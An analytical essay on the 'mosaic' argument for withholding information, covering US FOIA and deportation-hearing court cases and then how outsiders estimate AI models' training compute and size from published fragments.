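| Dates of release | As part of the same "roadmap" | Reynolds gave no reason at all, and the public needed the dates to learn how long the government had held people |

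Tatel would have sent the case back so that the government could justify withholding information for each detainee, or for each reasonably defined category of detainees. If the reasons were sensitive, the government could give them to the judge in private.

His approach would have removed much of the danger that Sentelle described. If the government had published only the names of people it had cleared, Al Qaeda could not have concluded that a member missing from the list had escaped notice, because his name might have been withheld. Some risk would have remained, because if the group already knew that a member had been in custody, his absence from the list would suggest that investigators were still interested in him. The government could have asked to withhold more names for that reason, but it would have had to make the argument. The majority instead let it withhold every name because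 of an inference that requires a complete list.

Tatel was also right that the government could distinguish between detainees when it wanted to. It had publicly announced several arrests, including José Padilla's, giving his name and the date and place of his arrest. Its lawyers said it had chosen these disclosures so as not to harm the investigation, and Sentelle accepted this, citing *Sims*. But in *Sims* the director of the CIA had explained the choice in an affidavit, whereas here only the lawyers defending the case had explained it. An agency that can decide name by name what to announce at a press conference should be able to do the same for a FOIA request.

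Secrecy made it harder to check the government's other claims. The majority repeated the government's assurance that every detainee had access to lawyers, courts and the press. The requesters had wanted the names partly so that they could find the detainees and ask them whether this was true. After the judges heard the case, the Justice Department's inspector general raised serious questions about those claims, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003).

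### Classification by compilation

The executive branch's own rule on combining harmless items is stricter than the mosaic argument that courts have accepted. Executive Order 13526, the order on classified information that President Obama signed in December 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship (section 1.7(e)). That association or relationship must meet the order's standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

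The general standard for classifying information is demanding on paper. According to Paulina Perlin's *Defense and Deference* (2020), the government must own, produce or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods. An official with classification authority must also determine that disclosure could be expected to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

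Suppose one unclassified document lists the towns where the army has warehouses and another lists the missile parts it keeps in storage. A table matching parts to towns would show where the army keeps a particular missile, which neither list shows. An official could classify the table and leave both lists unclassified. Printing the two lists on the same page would create nothing new to classify. This is the difference between the XOR secret and a secret that is simply a pair of facts.

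In a FOIA case, the agency may be predicting a compilation that an outsider would make. It holds one piece, such as the amount of a legal fee, and argues that a foreign analyst could combine it with other material, perhaps from the analyst's own files. The agency may not know whether that material exists. An official who applies section 1.7(e) has every item and can compare them with the compilation, as could a judge later. Section 1.7(e) also restricts only the combination and leaves the items available, while an agency that makes the mosaic argument under FOIA usually wants to withhold the item itself.

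The detainee case falls between the two. The requesters wanted a comprehensive list, which Sentelle called "a comprehensive diagram" of the investigation, so the judges had a real compilation to consider as a whole. But the government did not claim that the names were classified, and the danger also depended on what al Qaeda privately knew about its own members. The CIA's legal fees are a much clearer example of a compilation that only an outsider could make.

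If the items in a classified compilation are public, anyone with enough time and skill can put them together again. Classification then only forces them to do that work, but this may still be worthwhile, as with the Livermore physicists' bibliography.

### How the argument grew, and how often courts accept it

According to Pozen, the doctrine had hardly developed for years before agencies began using it more aggressively after September 11, 2001. The detainee ruling fits this account, because the court used an argument from cases about spies and intelligence methods to protect a law enforcement list under an exemption that does not mention national security. Schulhofer, who draws on Pozen, places the spread of mosaic claims earlier, after *Halperin*, and finds that courts usually accepted them. In two of his examples, both from 2005, courts let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947 and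 daily intelligence briefs written for Lyndon Johnson, who had left office in 1969.

In another of Schulhofer's examples, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit went further and let the CIA withhold all of its information that came from public sources. The court reasoned that if the agency had to pick out the harmless items, whoever made the decision "may miss some clue that foreign intelligence services would catch". This undercuts the original case for deference, because Haynsworth wanted judges to trust officials on the grounds that officials could see what an item meant. The Seventh Circuit deferred because CIA officials might miss an item's meaning too, and that reasoning would justify withholding anything.

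Perlin tried to measure how often judges accept weak claims under Exemption 1, which these examples do not show. She collected the affidavits and Vaughn indexes that agencies had submitted in court, graded their quality, and tested whether quality affected the outcome. Earlier researchers had modeled other factors, such as which judges sat on the panel, but had not examined the submissions. Courts upheld agencies' claims 76.2 percent of the time even when the submissions were substandard. Better submissions made no statistically significant difference to an agency's chance of winning.

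If judges uphold poorly explained claims about three times in four, as Perlin's result suggests, a ruling for the agency is weak evidence that anyone tested its prediction of harm. The study covers national security claims in general, so the figure is not a success rate for the mosaic argument. It also does not show that the government was wrong in those cases, since an agency can write a poor affidavit about a real secret. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the quality of an affidavit never matters. Schulhofer found that judges have forced the release of important national security records more often than one might expect.

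One of Perlin's examples is a case in which the court looked more closely at the withheld records. In 1981 the Washington Post asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran the year before. The dispute eventually covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, and the court took the rare step of appointing a special master, an outside expert, to examine a sample. The special master questioned several of the withholdings, and the department then reconsidered and released numerous documents. The department had not mentioned in its declarations or its Vaughn index that one of them contained the text of an Associated Press news report.

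## Deportation hearings and FBI files: courts that refused blanket secrecy

Many of the people detained after September 11 faced deportation, and the government wanted to keep their hearings secret as well as their names. On September 21, 2001, Michael Creppy, the chief immigration judge, ordered immigration judges to close every hearing in cases the Justice Department had designated "special interest." They had to keep out reporters, the public, relatives and friends, and could not confirm that such a case was on the docket. Newspapers in Michigan and New Jersey sued. In 2002 one federal appeals court struck the order down and another upheld it. The same government lawyer had made much the same mosaic argument to both courts.

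In both cases, the newspapers claimed a First Amendment right to attend the hearings rather than requesting records under FOIA, so FOIA's exemptions did not apply. The Supreme Court had recognized such a right for criminal trials in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), and courts now apply a two-part test to other proceedings. They ask whether the proceeding has traditionally been open ("experience") and whether public access plays "a significant positive role" in it ("logic"). If both are true, the government can close a hearing only to serve a compelling interest, with a restriction narrowly tailored to that interest and specific findings to support it.

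### Two rulings on one order

The Michigan case concerned Rabih Haddad, who had overstayed a tourist visa and ran an Islamic charity that the government suspected of funding terrorists. When relatives, reporters and Congressman John Conyers came to Haddad's bond hearing in December 2001, security officers announced without warning that it was closed. The immigration judge denied Haddad bail and closed two more hearings in January.

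The government defended the closures with sworn statements from officials, among them James Reynolds, whose declaration Tatel later criticized in the detainee case. It argued that terrorists could assemble "bits and pieces" of harmless testimony into a picture of the investigation, and that they could also learn from what a hearing left out. If the government presented its evidence against a man without mentioning the attack he was planning, his associates might infer that the government did not know about it.

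In the Sixth Circuit's *Detroit Free Press, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al* (2002), Judge Damon Keith accepted much of this. He agreed that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest and deferred to the officials' judgment that disclosing some of the information could impede their investigation. In *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* (2002), Comstock welcomed that part of the ruling on the Justice Department's behalf and disagreed with the rest.

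The order failed because it was too broad. The immigration judge had made no findings about Haddad and had closed his hearings because Creppy told her to. Keith thought the government could protect a source or witness with a protective order, or by showing the evidence to the judge in private. The government also controlled how much evidence it presented, and to deport someone for overstaying a visa, it had to prove only that he had entered for a fixed period and was still in the country after it ended. Creppy's order also left detainees and their lawyers free to describe the hearings to anyone. A rule issued in May 2002 let immigration judges order them to keep quiet, but Keith read it as applying only until the proceedings ended.

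Keith conceded that the mosaic risk might exist, but he would not let "speculation" justify such a drastic restriction. He also saw no limit to the argument, which the government could use to close any hearing, including a criminal trial. The Justice Department had closed Haddad's first three hearings but had since admitted that nothing disclosed in them threatened national security. Courts rarely get such evidence in these disputes. It shows that the order closed hearings for which the government had no security reason, though one man's hearings cannot show that every special-interest hearing was harmless.

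Six weeks later, the Third Circuit's *North Jersey Media Group, Inc.; New Jersey Law Journal v. John Ashcroft* (2002) reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. It relied mainly on a declaration by Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, who made the mosaic argument in more detail than most officials do. He conceded that the way one detainee had entered the country might reveal nothing important, but argued that the same fact about every special-interest detainee would let a terrorist group see "patterns of entry, what works and what doesn't". At the hearing, the government's lawyer gave a hypothetical example in which all thirty terrorists who tried to enter through New York succeeded and all thirty who tried Philadelphia failed.

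This is a real example of harm that no single hearing would cause, but deportation hearings only concern people who are already in the country. Open hearings might therefore show thirty entries through New York and none through Philadelphia, without showing whether anyone had tried Philadelphia. The group that sent the sixty men would already know whether anyone had, and presumably also which of them had arrived. The hearings would be more useful to a different group, or to one that had lost touch with its members.

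Chief Judge Edward Becker, who wrote the majority opinion, disagreed with Keith on two points, neither of which concerned the quality of the mosaic evidence. The first was whether deportation hearings had traditionally been open. Keith emphasized that Congress had repeatedly closed hearings for people seeking to enter the country but had never closed deportation hearings. Becker stressed that Congress had never guaranteed access to deportation hearings either, and he thought a 1964 regulation presuming them open was too recent and had too many exceptions to establish a tradition.

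The judges also differed on when to consider the danger. Keith first decided that the public had a right to attend and then required the government to justify overriding it. Becker counted the danger against openness when deciding whether the right existed. He acknowledged that Watson's claims were "to some degree speculative" and saw force in the newspapers' argument that speculation could not override a constitutional right. But he had found no right to override, so he held that the speculation was "not fatal". Both judges regarded the evidence as speculative, and the outcome depended on who had to prove what. The New Jersey ruling therefore supports the mosaic argument less strongly than its result suggests.

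Judge Anthony Scirica, in dissent, wrote that the government's point about harmless facts "seems correct". He wanted the government to make that point to an immigration judge, case by case and under seal, and the judge to give it substantial deference. Criminal courts already handled classified evidence in a similar way.

Watson argued that if judges closed some hearings and not others, their choices would show terrorists which activities interested investigators. Scirica's sealed procedure would hide the reasons for closing a hearing, but people turned away at the door would still know that it was closed. Creppy's order had the same defect, because it closed special-interest hearings and left ordinary ones open. Anyone who tried to attend Haddad's hearing could work out that the government had classified his case as special interest. The government would have had to close every deportation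 hearing in the country to remove that clue, and it did not ask to do so.

The Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the Michigan case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft*. The Supreme Court refused without explanation to review the other ruling in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft, Attorney General* (2003), leaving the two rulings in conflict.

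### The FBI's haystack

The FBI later tried to withhold a whole category of records to hide a few of them. The doctoral student Ryan Shapiro, the journalist Jeffrey Stein, the nonprofit National Security Counselors and the news organization Truthout had requested records of how the FBI handled earlier FOIA requests, some of them their own. These records included search slips, which list the files FBI analysts find when they look for records, and the analysts' notes.

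The FBI's difficulty came from three narrow provisions of FOIA called exclusions. They cover certain criminal investigations that the suspect does not know about, undisclosed informants, and classified FBI records on foreign intelligence or international terrorism. If an exclusion applies, the FBI can tell the requester that it has no records. But the search slip may list the file that the FBI has denied having. The FBI cannot plausibly deny that the slip exists, because analysts routinely produce one, and blacking out a line would reveal that the FBI was withholding something.

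Withholding only the revealing slips would not work either. The FBI gave the example of someone who asks for the records of fifty earlier requests. If the FBI released forty-nine sets and refused one, the refusal would suggest that it had used an exclusion. The FBI therefore decided to refuse every search slip and processing note from the past 25 years that came from a request for investigative files.

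Refusing some harmless slips as decoys would not have solved the problem, because a refusal would still have been evidence of an excluded file, just as an official objection could help confirm an account of the hydrogen bomb. Suppose the FBI refused every slip that listed an excluded file and a random tenth of the rest. The Justice Department had used an exclusion 145 times in the latest fiscal year, in 0.23 percent of its requests. At that rate, a refusal would raise the chance that a slip listed an excluded file only to about 2 percent. But if the requester had reason to suspect an investigation and the chance started at 20 percent, a refusal would raise it to 71 percent. The chance would stay the same only if the FBI refused every slip.

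In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2016), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the problem was serious but ruled that FOIA did not permit this solution. The FBI relied on Exemption 7(E), which protects investigative techniques and guidelines. Moss replied that analysts had created the slips to answer FOIA requests, not to enforce the law, and that the FBI had not identified any technique the slips would reveal. The FBI could not rely on the Glomar response either, because courts had never let an agency use it to withhold records that no exemption or exclusion protected.

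Moss also wrote that the FBI "is not making a 'mosaic' claim, nor could it". He was drawing a legal distinction, since the FBI was describing a mosaic effect in the everyday sense, in which forty-nine harmless slips and one refusal would together reveal a secret. In the detainee case, the appeals court had let an agency consider records together when deciding whether an exemption covered them. The FBI conceded that the vast majority of its slips were not exempt, but wanted to withhold them anyway to build what Moss called a "haystack" around the few that were. By his estimate, that meant withholding hundreds of unprotected records for each one that might reveal something. If the FBI needed such a power, it would have to ask Congress.

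A year later, Moss accepted a narrower claim. He found that the slips still in dispute were "part of a complex mosaic" about current FBI operations, according to *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling. The slips concerned one of the FBI's domestic terrorism priorities, on which it had received a "staggering number" of FOIA requests. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, reported that Shapiro had filed 58 requests in the case and that the FBI could now withhold such records only case by case.

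This time the FBI could point to a particular set of operations and an unusual number of related requests whose answers someone could compare. The legal standard was still easy to meet, because the FBI only had to show logically how release "might create a risk" that someone would evade the law. Moss read the sensitive parts of the FBI's declarations, but the public could not, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing the evidence was.

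### The FBI's own study of the mosaic effect

Shapiro also wanted to know what the FBI thought about the mosaic effect. In 1982 its director, William Webster, had published an article describing how requesters could expose informants and investigations by combining harmless FOIA releases with one another or with what they already knew. He mentioned a test called "Operation Mosaic". An account of that test could be valuable because the courts that accepted mosaic arguments had relied largely on officials' predictions.

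In the D.C. Circuit's *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*, decided in December 2019, Judge Williams did not rule on whether the mosaic argument was valid. He considered only whether the FBI had explained why it found nothing to release. An early search for "mosaic study" had produced a slip listing 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. The FBI then told Shapiro that no records met his request, and later that the files were either irrelevant or destroyed. Williams found three gaps in this account:

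- The FBI had not explained how it decided that files it first marked "responsive" were irrelevant.
- It had given no clear account of the files whose numbers it had blacked out.
- It had not explained how it knew that the missing files had been destroyed.

Another search, for "Operation Mosaic", had found five files. The FBI explained that two concerned a human trafficking operation involving a business with "Mosaic" in its name. It described the other three only as "counterintelligence and organized crime information", the two areas where Webster had thought the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. Williams sent the case back for a fuller explanation.

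Shapiro could identify the 28 files only because the FBI had given him the search slip, a type of record it had tried to withhold for 25 years at a time. Williams said the FBI might have been able to withhold the slip under Exemption 5. If it had, neither Shapiro nor the court would have known that the files needed explaining.

### The foreseeable-harm standard

Congress passed the FOIA Improvement Act in June 2016, five months after Moss's first ruling. Until then, FOIA itself had let an agency withhold anything that fitted an exemption, even if releasing it would do no harm. Under the Act, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. When an agency cannot release a whole record, it must also consider releasing part of it. The Act applies only to requests made after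 it became law, so it did not cover the Shapiro requests.

The D.C. Circuit explained what this requires in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021). Press organizations had requested records about an FBI agent who posed as an Associated Press journalist to trace a teenager making bomb threats. The FBI withheld some of the records under Exemption 5 to protect internal deliberations. The court held that an agency must explain concretely how releasing a particular type of record would harm its deliberations, not merely that it could. The FBI's boilerplate about candid discussion did not justify withholding draft reports, but the court let it withhold emails in which senior officials debated its undercover policy, because the harm was obvious from the context.

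An agency can therefore explain a group of similar records together, but the reason must fit that group. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), the same court sent back a ruling that had let the department withhold all of an outside monitor's report on the bank HSBC. The report fell under an exemption for bank examinations, but the trial judge still had to consider separately whether releasing it would cause foreseeable harm. The lawsuit over the White House framework for reviewing AI models also concerns a document the government withheld in full.

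Neither decision depended on a mosaic argument, but the standard is directly relevant to one. An official who writes only that a record "may reveal" something when combined with other information, as Reynolds did in the detainee case, has described only a possibility. To foresee harm, the official would need some idea of what a reader could combine the record with. The official need not name that information in public, since a judge can read a sealed declaration.

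The standard does not require an agency to release anything that another law forbids it to disclose, and it expressly does not affect Exemption 3. The CIA won both *Halperin* and *Sims* with a statute that falls under Exemption 3, so it could make the same mosaic arguments today without meeting the new standard. For classified records under Exemption 1, the standard may add little in practice, because an official must already expect damage to national security before classifying them.

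The foreseeable-harm standard's effect on companies' documents is less settled. *Argus Leader* removed the need to show competitive harm under Exemption 4 itself, but in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) the federal appeals court in New York held that the standard requires an agency to show harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The court found that the Food and Drug Administration had shown this for information about a drug trial, because competitors could use it. An agency may still argue that it need not show such harm because the Trade Secrets Act prohibits release. That law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

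### Why some claims failed

Keith and Moss both took the danger of the mosaic effect seriously. They rejected the government's claims because officials in each case had made a rule for an entire category without examining what was in it, and because the government then undermined these rules by admitting that Haddad's hearings had revealed nothing dangerous and that most of the search slips were not exempt.

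An agency can still withhold a whole category of records if it has reviewed them first. In July 2020, in another of Shapiro's cases, Judge Beryl Howell let the FBI withhold a category of documents under Exemption 7(A). The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020) records that the FBI had reviewed all the documents with the mosaic effect in mind and described the pending investigations that their release might affect.

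## Working out unpublished facts about AI models from public fragments

Judges in the mosaic cases usually had to rely on officials' predictions of what a reader could do with a record. Such predictions are less necessary for AI models, because outsiders have spent years publicly piecing together unpublished facts about them and showing their calculations. They most often try to estimate training compute, which interests both rivals and regulators.

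### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method counts the arithmetic. A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the reasoning. (Epoch is a research group that keeps a database of AI models.) For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

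C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The other method counts chip time:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the manufacturer lists for the chip. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. They fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent utilization as typical for large training runs.

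Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published enough to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives the training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is the budget that Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

For the second formula, Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chip. Meta's paper puts the speed at about 400 trillion operations per second for each chip when 16,384 of them ran together, a utilization of 41 percent. The result is

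(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 17 percent higher than the first estimate, so the two calculations agree fairly closely even though they share no inputs. The model card's figure covers all the chip time that training required, so it may include interruptions and slower stages that the first formula ignores.

A reader who didn't know Meta's utilization could still have estimated the training compute fairly closely. Assuming 30 to 50 percent instead of 41 gives a range of about 3.3 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it broke down the growth of training compute, but utilization varies so little that withholding it protects almost nothing. Other missing details matter more. For MedBERT, a medical model, Epoch found that not knowing the numerical precision, or whether the developers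 had used the chip's fastest circuits, could change the estimate by a factor of four.

### Any two figures reveal the third

If a developer publishes any two of compute, parameters and tokens, a reader can also use the first formula to calculate the third.

| What Meta might have published | Calculation | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute |
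| Compute and parameters | C ÷ (6 × N) | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Compute and tokens | C ÷ (6 × D) | 406 billion parameters |

The same is true of older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists all three figures for OpenAI's GPT-3: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. If any one of them were missing from the table, readers could estimate it from the other two. The chip-time formula can be reversed too. Dividing Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours by 16,384 chips gives about 78 days, so readers can estimate how long a company trained a model if it publishes its chip-hours and the size of its cluster.

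Publishing compute alone reveals less, but outsiders can still use it to estimate a model's size, because developers try to choose the number of parameters and tokens that makes the best use of their compute. Meta's experiments suggested that the best model for its compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what it built. An outsider without those results might have assumed the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Chinchilla, an earlier model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. They would then have estimated about 575 billion parameters for Llama, 42 percent too many.

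A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token. Only these "active" parameters count toward the total arithmetic, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to them alone. Someone who knows the compute and tokens for such a model can work out how many parameters are active, but not how many it has in total.

A regulator could use the same arithmetic to catch errors. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, pointed out that the duration of a training run, its compute and the size of its dataset should be in some proportion to one another. Officials can have more confidence in figures that fit together and can ask a company about any that don't. A developer that publishes only one figure prevents rivals from calculating the others, but it also prevents anyone from making this check. Belfield acknowledged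 that companies may consider these figures commercially sensitive, since rivals could learn about their costs, model performance and release dates.

### How much protection vagueness gives

Outsiders often have only rough values for the inputs, and the errors build up. Suppose that an estimate is the product of three inputs, each of which could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction. In logarithms the inputs add instead of multiplying, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The logarithm of the combined factor is therefore √3 × log 2, which makes the factor

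2^√3 ≈ 3.3.

If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 8. This rarely happens when the errors are independent, but it might well happen if an outsider took all three inputs from one bad leak.

If the developer then publishes an exact value for one of the three inputs, the uncertainty falls from a factor of 3.3 to about 2.7. A second exact value reduces it to 2, and a third removes it. The last disclosure removes the most uncertainty, as with the XOR secret, so a developer can retain much of its protection by keeping one input vague.

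In its announcement for a general audience, Meta said only that it had used "over 15 trillion tokens". A reader who assumed exactly 15 trillion would have estimated Llama's compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an error of 4 percent, so the rounding hid almost nothing. If Meta had instead published the parameter count and said that compute was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a reader could have concluded only that the model had seen between about 4 and 41 trillion tokens. A regulator would still have learned that the model was above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A wide range can therefore protect commercial details while still showing whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, unless the true figure is close to that threshold.

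### Estimates for models whose developers withheld the figures

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or how the company built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, without saying which reason applied to which item. The competitive reason is easy to understand, but it is harder to see how the number of parameters alone would help anyone do harm.

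OpenAI had left out the main inputs to both formulas, so Epoch AI turned to secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Its database has put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it is 90 percent sure that they are within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and it gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative one. Taken literally, a factor of 31 would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released two years later. Yet Epoch also listed GPT-4 among the models "known" to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The label reflects whichever of Epoch's figures for a model is least certain, which may not be compute, so the true uncertainty about GPT-4's compute may be smaller, though the 2 × 10²⁵ figure is still an estimate.

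When Epoch lacks even secondhand reports of a model's compute, it can estimate the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of many models whose compute it knows, then finds how much compute a typical model would need to match the score of the model in question. A developer that publishes a score to advertise its model therefore also reveals evidence about the model's compute. This evidence is misleading if the model learned unusually efficiently, so Epoch suggests comparing the model only with others of similar efficiency.

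An estimate of a model's training compute may reveal little about its quality, as Grok 4 illustrates. Epoch's database has put Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times its figure for GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked other companies' improvements in training methods. If so, a rival that learned Grok 4's compute would have learned roughly what xAI spent, but not the methods that let other companies spend less.

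Past trends would have been a poor guide to the training compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They implied about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argued that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large mass of text. Outsiders could thus say with some confidence which of the two unpublished figures was larger while remaining unsure of either. Post-training also makes the first formula less reliable, because models now generate a great deal of text as they practice on problems, and generating a token takes fewer operations than learning from one.

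For the predecessor, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the training hardware than about the total compute. Drawing on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, it estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. If the chips ran as fast as Meta's did, the total would be between about 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also used its hardware and time estimates to calculate what OpenAI would have paid to rent the chips, which a competitor might well find more useful than the compute figure. OpenAI could not have prevented the satellite photographs through any disclosure policy of its own. Belfield expects the location of large training runs to become more obvious as clusters grow.

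Outsiders have estimated OpenAI's total stock of chips from the power figures it disclosed. OpenAI said its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a higher figure, the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt.

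Perhaps the clearest mosaic came from MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that went public in early 2026. They had to disclose how much they spent on computing for research and development, and they had already published most of their models. Epoch AI could combine the filings with the models to estimate how much of the spending went on final training runs, which neither source shows alone. Epoch had previously made such an estimate only for OpenAI. It thought about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 had gone on the final runs for released models, and the rest on experiments and other research. The fraction matters commercially because it suggests how much trial and error a competitor would have to pay for.

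Totals can be easier to estimate than their parts. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the author did not have a great estimate for each of the five best-resourced developers, but thought the evidence was enough to estimate their combined share of the world's AI compute. A combined estimate helps policymakers who want to know how concentrated the industry is, while leaving a competitor unsure about any one company.

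Developers can also leak facts through their products. In 2024 researchers found that OpenAI's and Google's paid APIs had revealed some of their models' internal dimensions. The companies changed the APIs afterwards.

### Closed models of 2026

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of some models released in 2026 whose developers published neither their parameter counts nor their compute. It does this by asking the models obscure factual questions. A small model that reasons well can work out the answer to a math problem, but it can't deduce the year a minor bridge opened. It has to have stored that fact, and storing more facts takes more parameters.

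Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, discarded the ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open models whose sizes were known. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then estimated the sizes of closed models from their scores.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
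| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 0.89 trillion | 0.28 to 2.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The ranges are wide, and some of the central estimates are probably wrong. The estimated size of Anthropic's Opus models falls by almost three quarters between versions 4.5 and 4.8. Li attributes this to the later versions refusing to answer more often, since the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A tenfold difference in size corresponds to 16 points on the score, so a model that refuses an extra five questions in every hundred, all of which it could have answered, will look about half its true size. The largest estimates are also less reliable because only two of the open models Li used to fit the curve were that large.

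*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates, from the memory of the chips that serve such models, that Opus 4.5 "probably" has multiple trillions of parameters. Li's central estimate is less than half of that, although the top of Li's range would allow it. The two methods use different inputs, and if they had agreed, as they did for Llama, the model's size would have been largely exposed. Their disagreement suggests that Anthropic has kept it fairly secret.

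Li's questions may also reveal how a company's models are related. Separately trained models rarely invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but versions of the same model often do. By this test, each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 looks more like a new training run than an update, though Li had as few as 11 shared failures for some pairs and could not verify the result. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warned that competitors could learn of a new training run well before release from details about model families.

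No training compute estimate with a documented method appears to be public for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, and Li's figures don't provide one. Scores on the factual questions followed total parameters more closely than active parameters, but the compute formula requires active parameters. A reader would also need the number of training tokens and some idea of how much post-training the developer had done.

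If no such estimate exists, withholding has worked, at least against people who rely on public sources. OpenAI and Anthropic could still publish scores and descriptions of their models, as long as they kept enough of the formula's inputs vague at the same time. But the lack of a public estimate is weak evidence that rivals know equally little. Competitors hire one another's employees and know what their own training runs required, so they may have good estimates that they have no reason to publish. The estimate for GPT-4 also depended on reports that surfaced after its release, and similar reports may yet appear for newer models.

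The public may therefore have less of this information than rivals do. Epoch AI, for example, projects how many models will exceed a given amount of compute, which is useful to anyone drafting a law with a compute threshold. It can count only models whose compute it can estimate, so a secretive developer's models may be missing from the data.

### What a benchmark jump tells a rival

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the AIME, a difficult high school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

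A competitor who saw only those two numbers would have learned that a very large improvement was possible, which is a commercial idea hazard. The competitor could not have told from the numbers alone what caused it. OpenAI might have built a much larger model, found better data or accidentally trained on the exam questions. Epoch's method of inferring compute from scores might well have pointed to a larger model.

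Along with the numbers, OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. It also published two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME. In one, accuracy rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose as the model spent longer thinking about each problem. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes, so a rival couldn't learn how much it had used, but could see that both kinds of compute improved accuracy and that neither had obviously stopped doing so.

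Narrowing down the possible methods can save a competitor a lot of work. Suppose a company has ten research ideas, exactly one of which will produce the improvement, and no reason to prefer any of them. If it tries them one at a time, it will need 5.5 attempts on average, or 1.5 if an announcement narrows the list to two. The announcement may help even more if the company had doubted that any of the ideas would work, because without it the company might not have tried any of them.

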